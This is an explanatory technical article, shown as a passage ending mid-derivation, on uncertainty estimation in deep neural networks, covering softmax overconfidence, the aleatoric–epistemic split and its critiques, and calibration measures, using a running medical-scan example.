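# Uncertainty estimation in deep neural networks and how to communicate it to users

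## What a network's probabilities say and leave out

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning means estimating how likely a neural network's prediction is to be wrong, or how far off it may be. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Its weights are the numbers that control these calculations, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the known answers in a collection of examples. Deep networks are now used in driving, medical diagnosis and environmental monitoring, where being right on average is not enough. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that people may not question a wrong answer that a model gives with 95% confidence, whereas a report of high uncertainty lets a person intervene before anyone acts. The subject therefore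 includes both the statistics of producing and checking uncertainty estimates and the study of how people read them.

The running example is a network that takes a medical scan and returns a probability of cancer. Its developers trained it on past scans with known diagnoses. For a new patient's scan, it returns 0.88.

### From raw scores to a predictive distribution

The last layer of such a network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any number. A fixed formula then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1. With two possible answers, the formula is the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit for cancer. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12.

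With more than two answers the network produces one logit for each, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the scan network classifies each scan as healthy tissue, a benign growth or cancer, and the logits for one scan are 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

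Those three numbers are the predictive distribution, the probabilities a model assigns to every possible answer for one input. When the answer is a quantity, such as the diameter of a tumour, the task is called regression, and a plain network returns a single number with no measure of uncertainty. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) describes the common remedy, which is to have the network output the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. A mean of 14 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm put about 95% of the probability between 8 and 20 mm, provided that a bell curve is the right shape and the network's standard deviation is correct.

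Often one wants the whole distribution boiled down to a single figure, for instance to sort a day's scans from clearest to most doubtful. Dong (2023), in *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks*, lists the usual choices: the largest probability (what most papers mean by "confidence"), the margin between the top two, and the entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

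Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, a split of 0.88 and 0.12 has 0.53, and a distribution that puts all its probability on one answer has zero. The three-way scan above has 1.20 bits, and the maximum for three answers is 1.58.

All these measures rank the scans in the same order when there are two possible answers, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, the distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same largest probability, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits. Entropy also doesn't depend on what the answers mean. An even split between healthy tissue and a benign growth has the same entropy as an even split between a benign growth and cancer, although the second matters more to a patient.

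### What the softmax discards

Logits of 0, 1 and 2 give softmax probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and so do logits of 10, 11 and 12. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities don't reflect their overall level.

The level of the logits can carry information. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compare two small photographs to which the same trained network assigns top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classifies the first correctly but ranks the true label of the second only 27th. A score computed from the logits before the softmax, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), is 32.49 for the first photograph and 14.08 for the second. The researchers presumably chose this pair for its strong contrast, but the score also tends to fall across the whole test set as images get harder.

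Because the probabilities must sum to one, they also can't show that an input belongs to none of the network's classes. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that returns 0.15 and 0.85 for a picture of a cactus. Gawlikowski and colleagues explain why the result is seldom 50/50. The image's features may fit one class badly and the other even worse, and the softmax turns the better fit into a high probability. A network that reads chest scans would treat a knee scan the same way.

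Even a true 50/50 is hard to interpret. The scan may be too blurred for any reader to decide, which is noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty). Or the training set may have contained nothing like it, which is a gap in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The doctor would order a sharper scan in the first case and ignore the network in the second, but she can't tell from a single probability which case applies.

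### Confidence far from the training data

Softmax probabilities can reasonably be taken seriously where training examples are plentiful. Training usually penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and Dong sets out the argument that this penalty is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability of each answer given the input. So if the training set contains many scans of a certain kind and 88% of them turned out to be cancer, training pushes the output for that kind towards 0.88. Whether real networks get there is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. But the penalty applies only at the training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the output for other inputs.

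Suppose a simplified scan network uses a single measurement x, such as the standardized brightness of a shadow, and training has produced a logit of 2x. Every training scan had x between −2 and 2. At x = 1, the logit is 2 and the probability of cancer is 0.88. At x = 2, the edge of the training data, the probability is 0.98. If a new scan has x = 10, perhaps because of a metal implant or a scanner fault, the logit is 20 and the probability is about two billionths below 1. The entropy is less than a ten-millionth of a bit. By every measure discussed so far, this is the most certain prediction the network has made, even though x is five times the upper limit of the training data.

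Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the toy is no accident. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, and a large share of deep networks use it between layers. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. A network of linear layers and ReLUs cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
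2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the point αx at some stage enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From there each logit grows in proportion to α, each at its own rate. The logit with the highest rate pulls away from the others, and the gap grows without limit.
4. The softmax depends only on the gaps, so the probability of that class tends to one.

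The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no region has two classes whose logits change in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it. Dividing all logits by a constant, a standard fix for overconfidence, does not help, because the gaps between logits still grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, because the predictions the theorem describes have high confidence.

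Hein and colleagues concede that their theorem does not directly apply to real images, which cannot be scaled up without limit because pixel values lie between zero and one. They therefore ran the construction as an experiment, scaling up images of random noise to find the smallest factor that brought 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. When they forced the scaled noise back into the range of zero to one, at least 98.7% of the images still received confidence above 95%. The result was milder for ordinary unfamiliar pictures. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average top probability of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which is lower but still too high to be much of a warning.

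This overconfidence comes more from the architecture than from the softmax. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, because their logits depend on the distance to stored training points and fade to zero as that distance grows. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the ReLUs but treat the trained weights as uncertain. They show that, for two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough to keep confidence far from the data below a bound that is less than one.

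If the slope of 2 in the toy example is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over the plausible slopes (using Kristiadi and colleagues' approximation) gives a probability of 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.96 at x = 10. The probability stays below 0.97 however large x becomes, because the typical logit and the spread of logits both grow in proportion to x. But 0.96 is still very confident for a place with no data, so "fixes" in the title of their earlier paper seems generous. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses this weakness by adding a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The spread then grows faster than the typical logit, and the probabilities become as uncertain as they can be.

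Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that an ordinary image classifier gives less cause for worry than the toy example suggests, because one- and two-dimensional examples are misleadingly simple. When the input is a single measurement, an unfamiliar input tends to be a magnified training example, but an unfamiliar photograph rarely is. The later layers of a deep network also filter for the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image seldom has those features in the usual combinations, so the responses are weaker and the logits lie closer together.

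Test results support this view. A common measure is the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Across the datasets and networks that Pearce and colleagues survey, plain softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99%, and methods built to detect unfamiliar images typically add only 1 to 5 points. In their own tests on five standard image sets, softmax confidence averaged 88.4%, which is 11.6 points short of a perfect score. They attribute 4.2 of those points to extrapolation of the kind in the toy example, together with ambiguous training images that complicate the comparison. They attribute the other 7.4 to overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image end up at the same point in the network's final layer.

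Overlap is arguably the worse problem, because no score computed from that layer can separate the two images. The tests were also easy. A network that Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned on cancer images reached 99.3%, but it only had to flag satellite pictures, pets, flowers and beans as unfamiliar. A hospital needs to catch scans from a new machine or of a disease missing from the training set, and Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may do less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data. They also do not address calibration. Their result supports softmax confidence as a fair way to detect grossly wrong inputs, but does not guarantee that it will catch them.

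### Uses of a better estimate, and four ways to get one

An uncertainty estimate is useful if somebody can act on it. When its uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, the scan network can abstain and leave the case to a radiologist. Its developers can use the estimates to decide which unlabelled scans to pay experts to label, a practice called active learning. A monitoring system can flag inputs of the wrong kind, such as the knee scan.

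These uses have different requirements. A hospital that sends the most doubtful tenth of its scans to a radiologist only needs the scans ranked correctly by doubt. It needs accurate probabilities if it is weighing the risks of a biopsy against the chance of cancer. In active learning, the source of the doubt also matters, because labeling a hopelessly blurred scan wastes money, while labeling a clear scan of a rare kind may provide information the network lacks.

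Gawlikowski and colleagues sort the methods by how many networks they use and whether those networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output:

- Single deterministic methods take the estimate from one pass through one network with fixed weights, which either outputs the uncertainty itself or has a separate tool attached for the job.
- Bayesian methods treat the weights as random, so that two passes of the same scan generally give different answers.
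- Ensemble methods combine the predictions of several different deterministic networks.
- Test-time augmentation keeps one deterministic network and feeds it several altered copies of the scan, rotated or stretched for instance, to see how far the predictions vary.

The division reflects the amount of computation fairly well, since only ensembles require training several networks and only single deterministic methods need just one pass per scan. Gillis and Trappenberg criticise it for being less helpful to someone who wants to know what kind of uncertainty a method captures. Their own five families include one for Monte Carlo dropout and another for methods that imitate ensembles with less computation, but none for test-time augmentation. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a network at each pass, and the older survey groups it with Bayesian methods. Prediction sets, which return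 several possible answers with a guarantee, fall outside both schemes because the procedure that produces them works with any model.

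## Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

A model can give a 50/50 result for two reasons: noise in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for rolling dice), and gaps in the model's knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge). Aleatoric uncertainty covers only the noise or ambiguity that remains given the inputs the model receives. Both terms are much older than deep learning, but they spread through the field after Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, described epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can explain away. On this account, a network that has rarely seen a certain kind of tumour improves once it has seen more of them, but collecting other scans does not make a blurred scan clearer.

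### Learning how noisy an input is

Noise varies from scan to scan. A tumour with a sharp outline is easy to measure, and one with a fuzzy edge may get a different diameter from every radiologist. To teach this variation to a network that outputs a mean f(x) and a variance σ(x)², Kendall and Gal penalise each training example with

(y − f(x))² / 2σ(x)² + ½ log σ(x)²

where y is the measured diameter. Suppose the network is wrong by 6 mm. If it had claimed a standard deviation of 1 mm, the penalty is 18. A claim of 6 mm brings it down to 2.3, and a claim of 20 mm raises it again to 3.0, because the logarithm punishes exaggerated doubt. For a single error, the best claim is the size of the error itself. The network can't know that size in advance, so across many scans that look alike it does best to output their average squared error. Nobody has to label the scans with their noise levels.

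Dividing by σ² also reduces the influence of errors on noisy scans during training, which Kendall and Gal call learned attenuation. They report gains of 1 to 3% over ordinary networks at labelling the parts of street scenes and estimating depth. For classification, their network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every logit, and they average the softmax probabilities over many noisy samples of the logits. The sampling adds little computation because the scan passes through the network only once.

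The variance output can't identify inputs unlike the training data, as Kendall and Gal acknowledge. It also includes errors that aren't noise. If the network is too simple to measure irregular tumours properly, it makes large errors on them, and the penalty trains it to output a large σ. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* argues more generally that methods ignoring a model's systematic errors overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty.

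### Splitting the total

To estimate what a network doesn't know, the standard approach compares several models that all fit the training data. These may be samples from the posterior, the distribution over network weights that remains plausible after training, or the members of a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the formula that most researchers use:

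total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The expected entropy, which is the average of the models' separate entropies, represents the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information, which represents the epistemic part. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the diagnosis would disappear, on average, if we learned which model was right.

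Take two patients and four plausible models:

| | Probabilities of cancer | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Patient B | 0.02, 0.98, 0.02, 0.98 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

Both averages are 0.5, so a doctor who sees only the average can't tell the two cases apart. But all four models give patient A a probability near 0.5, whereas for patient B some give a probability near 0 and others near 1. Patient A probably needs a different examination. A human should read patient B's scan, and the developers would do well to collect more labelled scans like it.

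For quantities, the corresponding rule uses variances:

total variance = mean of the variances + variance of the means

Suppose four models estimate a tumour's diameter at 10, 14, 14 and 18 mm, each with a standard deviation of 3 mm. The mean of the variances is 9 and the variance of the estimates is 8, so the total variance is 17, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 mm. Slightly more than half of the total variance is aleatoric.

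Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty has practical uses. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use it to choose informative training examples in data with complicated noise, where selecting by total uncertainty alone would favor examples too noisy to learn from. Kendall and Gal show a street scene in which their model missed a footpath, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose there but its aleatoric estimate did not.

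The usual interpretation of these formulas combines three claims:

1. All predictive uncertainty is either aleatoric or epistemic.
2. The epistemic part is the part that more data would remove.
3. Mutual information measures the epistemic part.

Each is plausible for patients A and B. None of them holds without qualification.

### Where the boundary lies

Suppose half of all patients whose scans look like patient A's have cancer. The models will return 0.5 for her however many scans the developers add to the training data, so her uncertainty is aleatoric. The hospital then adds a blood test to the network's inputs. The test separates the sick from the healthy very well, but few past patients have taken it, so the four retrained models differ on whether a high value indicates cancer or its absence. They now return 0.02, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.98 for patient A, the same pattern as patient B's. The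 total entropy of her prediction is still 1 bit, but 0.86 bits of it are now epistemic instead of aleatoric.

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* illustrates the same effect with a plot of two overlapping classes. Adding a second measurement separates the classes and so lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also raises epistemic uncertainty by spreading the training points over a larger space with more empty regions. Similarly, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its toss better than chance, even though coin tosses are the textbook example of randomness.

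The kind of uncertainty depends on what the model measures and which relationships it can represent, so it isn't a fixed property of the patient or the coin. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two kinds a modelling decision about where to stop refining, and engineers who study structural reliability made much the same argument years ago. This causes few problems as long as everyone keeps the inputs and the class of models fixed, which is why the definition of aleatoric uncertainty above includes the words "given the inputs the model receives". But "irreducible", the usual synonym for aleatoric, is a poor choice of word, because measuring something new can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. For example, a doctor can reduce it by ordering a sharper scan.

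Some uncertainty may be neither aleatoric nor epistemic. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* adds an "ontological" kind, which is doubt about whether the variables, categories and models are adequate. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando argue in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* for a separate uncertainty about the domain. For example, four models might all return 0.02 for the knee scan sent to a chest network, which would make both the aleatoric and epistemic values low. "Epistemic" can be defined broadly enough to include such uncertainty, but the entropy formula won't measure it.

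### Ignorance that more of the same data can't cure

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disproves the claim that more data removes epistemic uncertainty, using a construction small enough to check by hand. In a medical version of it, every training scan shows a common kind of growth, and a random half of those growths are malignant. A new patient has a rare kind that is either always malignant or always benign. Both possibilities are equally likely, and the common growths give no information about which is true.

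The total uncertainty about this patient is 1 bit. Anyone who knew the rule for rare growths would be certain, so the expected entropy is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. A biopsy of one rare growth would remove this uncertainty, but a million more scans of common growths would not change it.

The whole bit is epistemic according to the formula, but it can't be epistemic according to the definition, because more training data doesn't reduce it. If every uncertainty is one kind or the other, the bit must then be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part under the formula is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the field's measure and its definition.

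Real training sets usually contain a few rare cases, so more data helps, though perhaps very slowly. Suppose one training scan in 10,000 shows the rare growth, and its hidden rule holds in 90% of cases. Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 5,000 scans, which contain only half a rare case on average.

More information can even increase epistemic uncertainty, as the blood test did. In a minimal example adapted from Young, a fair coin flip determines the diagnosis, and a second, independent flip determines whether a positive test indicates cancer or health. Before the test, knowing how to interpret it would not help predict the diagnosis, so the mutual information between the two is zero. After the test, knowing the interpretation is enough to determine the diagnosis, so the mutual information is 1 bit. In a separate simulation, Young increased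 the number of ordinary training points from 2 to 32, and the epistemic term for a point outside their range rose by about 25%, though from a very small base.

One defence is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that this gives up the original definition, because reducibility then depends on which data one is allowed to collect. He also argues that common practice relies on the literal definition, since active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source, and researchers validate estimators by showing that the estimates shrink as the dataset grows. He seems right about practice. The worry isn't entirely new, though. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues had already observed in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) that reducibility depends on what one counts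 as knowledge, and Young credits earlier critics with the general idea and claims only the proof as his own.

The result refutes the idea that missing knowledge is whatever more data removes, but not the whole distinction between noise and missing knowledge. The rare growth is still a clear case of missing knowledge. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more data from the same source would reduce and the kind that only data from somewhere else would reduce. A hospital would benefit from knowing which kind it has, because the first calls for scanning more patients and the second for seeking out patients of a kind it has never scanned.

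### What mutual information measures

The entropy formula can classify uncertainty as mostly aleatoric even when a person knows nothing about the system. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Averaging the entropy over all the possible biases gives the aleatoric part, 0.72 bits. The remaining 0.28 bits are mutual information, the epistemic part.

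Wimmer and colleagues test the measures against axioms, which are properties they think any measure of uncertainty should have. One axiom is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when all possibilities are equally plausible. Mutual information fails this test because it is higher for a trick coin, known to have either two heads or two tails, than for a coin of completely unknown bias, even though the person knows much more about the trick coin. Its value for the trick coin is 1 bit. Another axiom is that total uncertainty should rise when beliefs about the bias spread out around the same average. Total entropy fails this test because it depends only on the average, so it is 1 bit for a coin known to be fair, a coin of completely unknown bias and the trick coin.

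These two failures are not decisive, because mutual information ranks the two coins sensibly if the next toss is what matters. Learning which trick coin it is would settle that toss, while learning the bias of an arbitrary coin would usually leave a lot of doubt. Wimmer and colleagues grant that one may regard the uncertainty about the outcome as equal for both coins. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "epistemic". *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025), which questions whether the dichotomy helps developers of language-model agents, lists several rival definitions, including the number of models that still fit the data, the amount those models disagree, and the distance from familiar examples. An arbitrary coin has more possible biases than a trick coin but less disagreement among them, so the first two definitions rank the coins in opposite orders.

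A stronger objection is that the figure of 0.72 bits may not describe the coin's own randomness, which could be anything from 0 bits (a two-headed coin) to 1 (a fair coin). Wimmer and colleagues point out that the aleatoric estimate is an average over the learner's beliefs, so ignorance distorts it too. If a few thousand tosses show that the coin is fair, the total uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the data have removed none of it. If the coin lands heads 98% of the time, the total falls to 0.14 bits, a reduction of 0.86. The predicted reduction of 0.28 bits is correct only as an average over all the coins one might have had.

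*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. Under certain assumptions, mutual information estimates how much the entropy will fall after unlimited data, but the estimate can be bad. In the paper's simulations, the error is large when the model has seen few examples and shrinks as it sees more. This is a problem because people consult epistemic estimates mostly when data are scarce. Mutual information still works well in active learning, where it beats total entropy at choosing which examples to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because it tracks how much the next example will teach the model about its parameters, rather than the effect of unlimited data.

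If ignorance affects both estimates, they should tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), by Mucsányi and colleagues, is the main benchmark on this question, and Bickford Smith and colleagues cite it as evidence that the estimators are entangled. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), a paper on property valuation, gives correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across 19 estimators and 13 tasks, but these figures are less certain because the paper reports them second-hand and credits a different study.

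When a scan is easy, all the models return about 0.99 and both parts of the uncertainty are close to zero. A test set with many easy cases will therefore show some positive correlation between the two parts, even if the formula separates them perfectly in the hard cases. But a correlation of 0.999 would mean that the second number adds almost nothing to the first, and a hospital could not use the second number to decide between another examination and more training data.

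Agreement among models can also mislead. Young trained groups of eight small networks on many simulated versions of the rare-growth problem, with the hidden rule holding 90% of the time. The true mutual information stayed at 0.53 bits, but the estimate from the networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end. Each network had learned the best available answer, which is to predict a probability of 0.5, so the rare growth ended up looking like patient A. For a deep ensemble trained once on a single dataset, Young shows in simple linear models that disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights, which the developer sets and which may have no connection to the true uncertainty.

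### Repairing the formulas or replacing them

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) attributes to Sale and colleagues (2026) the view that the distinction still holds and that the trouble comes from the limits of current mathematical frameworks. The objections so far are largely compatible with this view. A blurred scan and an unfamiliar tumour still call for different actions, and uncertainty about the tumour is epistemic on any reasonable understanding of the word. But the distinction is of limited use to a hospital that needs a numerical estimate if no formula captures it reliably.

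Alamri and colleagues try to explain where the formulas come from. Draw a diagnosis from a model's own predictive distribution, score it by the negative logarithm of its true probability, and average over draws and models. This average, the expected subjective risk, is high when the models favour diagnoses that are in reality unlikely. It splits into three parts:

expected subjective risk = bias + mutual information + expected entropy

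The last two are the epistemic and aleatoric terms. The bias is the divergence between the models' average prediction and the truth. If the true probability of cancer were 0.9 for both patients, the bias would be 0.74 bits for each, on top of the 1 bit that the standard formula divides up. Nobody can compute the bias without knowing the truth, and comparing patient A's four models would not reveal it because they all make the same mistake.

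Different scoring rules produce different pairs of terms. Squared error, for example, produces variances. Alamri and colleagues conclude that researchers who disagree about measures have often just chosen different losses. This explains much of the variety in formulas, but it doesn't show that more data would remove the term labelled epistemic, so Young's objection still applies.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose replacing the vocabulary of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They start from the decision somebody has to make and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This definition gives the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss, so both older measures are special cases.

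Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10, an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1, and correct decisions have no loss. At a cancer probability of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 for a biopsy and 5 for sending the patient home. The doctor orders the biopsy, so the uncertainty, measured as expected loss, is 0.5 for both patients. If more data would reveal which of patient B's models is right, her probability will become either 0.02, where going home has an expected loss of 0.2, or 0.98, where a biopsy has an expected loss of 0.02. These average 0.11, so 0.39 of her 0.5 is reducible. None of patient A's uncertainty is reducible, because the models all agree. Entropy is the same at 0.02 and 0.98, but the expected loss in this example is ten times as large at 0.02.

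The reducible part also depends on a stated plan for collecting data. Uncertainty about the rare growth is entirely reducible if the plan is to biopsy rare growths, but not at all if the plan is to scan more common ones. Calculating the exact split requires knowing what the model would predict after unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this and advise people to estimate the benefit of a realistic amount of new data instead. They also insist on checking predictions against real outcomes, because no quantity computed from the model alone can show whether the model is trustworthy.

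A more practical response is to take the two estimates from separate sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this for text. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among five small predictors attached to a language model, and aleatoric uncertainty with a separate output trained to predict how much human annotators disagree. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score from the smallest model correlated at 0.74 with the rate at which annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble. The advantage was much smaller on a dataset of emotions (0.18 against 0.11), and on the reviews the model was somewhat less accurate than the ensemble (68.2% against 71.1%).

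Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the two scores cannot reduce to a single score because they come from different parameters. This claim is too strong, since the scores can still rise together. Unsurprisingly, an output trained on annotator disagreement also predicts it better than methods that never had those labels. But the labels do give the aleatoric estimate a real target. A hospital could copy the idea by having several radiologists read the same scans, though their disagreement would measure how ambiguous a scan is to radiologists, who can all make the same mistake.

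## How uncertainty estimates are judged: calibration and ranking

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If the scan network gives a patient a 0.88 probability of cancer and she turns out to be healthy, the network may still be reliable, because 12 in every 100 such patients should be healthy. Testing the estimates requires a large set of patients with known diagnoses whose scans weren't used in training. Developers use this set to check the network's calibration and its ranking, meaning whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones.

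### A calibrated model can be useless

The scan network is calibrated if 80% of the patients it gives a 0.8 probability of cancer have cancer, and the proportions match at every other probability too. A more accurate network can be less well calibrated. For example, a network that is right 95% of the time but whose confidence is always 0.99 is overconfident, while one that is right 60% of the time and whose confidence is always 0.60 is calibrated.

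Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model that ignores the scans and gives every patient the base rate, 0.10, is perfectly calibrated. It is also 90% accurate if probabilities below 0.5 count as negative results. But because every patient gets the same probability, the model doesn't help a doctor decide whom to examine. A second model gives 900 patients a probability of 0.02 and the other 100 a probability of 0.82. If 18 of the 900 and 82 of the 100 have cancer, this model is also perfectly calibrated, and the doctor can examine the 100 higher-risk patients first.

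The problem also occurs in real data. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 methods of classifying rows of a table, such as patient records. One method, which predicts the overall frequency of each class, had the best average rank on a measure of calibration error. But only three of the other methods tended to do worse on log loss, the negative-logarithm penalty usually used in training.

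### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how well a network is calibrated. To draw one, developers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, here the probability the network assigns to its top answer. Each bin becomes a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical. The points of a calibrated network lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

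The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Here is the calculation for 100 scans:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
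| 60 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.11. Both points lie below the diagonal, so the network is overconfident. The ECE doesn't show this because it ignores the direction of the gaps.

### What the average hides

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gets 36 of 50 predictions right at a confidence of 0.62, and 34 of 50 right at a confidence of 0.78. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 70%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 raises the ECE to 0.10.

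Very narrow bins, by contrast, can make a well-calibrated network look miscalibrated because each bin holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 predictions, the gap shrinks to about 0.01. The ECE therefore depends on the size of the test set and the choice of bins as well as on the network. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) cites this sensitivity as one reason two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the same method of improving calibration.

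A model with a low average gap can still have a large gap in one bin. *TabTune* (2025) reports both for TabPFN, a network pretrained to classify new tables from labelled examples in its input. On one suite of datasets, its ECE was about 0.03, but its maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, was about 0.25. The worst bin may contain few predictions, so some of that gap could be due to chance.

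The ECE also usually measures the calibration of only the top answer. Suppose the three-way scan network often gives 0.6 to a benign growth, 0.3 to healthy tissue and 0.1 to cancer. Of the patients with this result, 60% have a benign growth, 10% are healthy and 30% have cancer. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the risk of cancer is three times the network's estimate. Berta and colleagues distinguish this top-class calibration from full calibration, which requires the probability of every outcome to match how often that outcome occurs.

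Miscalibration that affects only some patients is more serious for a hospital. Suppose the hospital has an old scanner and a new one, and equal numbers of patients from each receive a cancer probability of 0.80. If 70% of the patients from the old scanner and 90% of those from the new one have cancer, the overall rate is 80% and the reliability diagram looks perfect. The hospital will notice the problem only if it checks calibration separately for each scanner. Calibration is an average over everyone who receives the same probability, so a model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for a particular group. The base-rate model is an extreme case because it is wrong for every group whose cancer rate differs from 10%.

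Estimates of quantities can also be less well calibrated for some cases than overall. A network that estimates tumour diameters is calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true diameter in 90% of cases. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often intervals contained the true value across 81 tabular datasets, and then within a slice of each dataset chosen for poor results. Every method did worse in the slice than overall. The difference was small for the best pretrained networks, but XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, fell far short both overall and in the slice, despite having the widest intervals.

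### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. The Brier score and log loss are proper, which means the expected penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one.

A little algebra shows why this holds for the Brier score. If a share q of the patients who receive the probability p have cancer, their average penalty is

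q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

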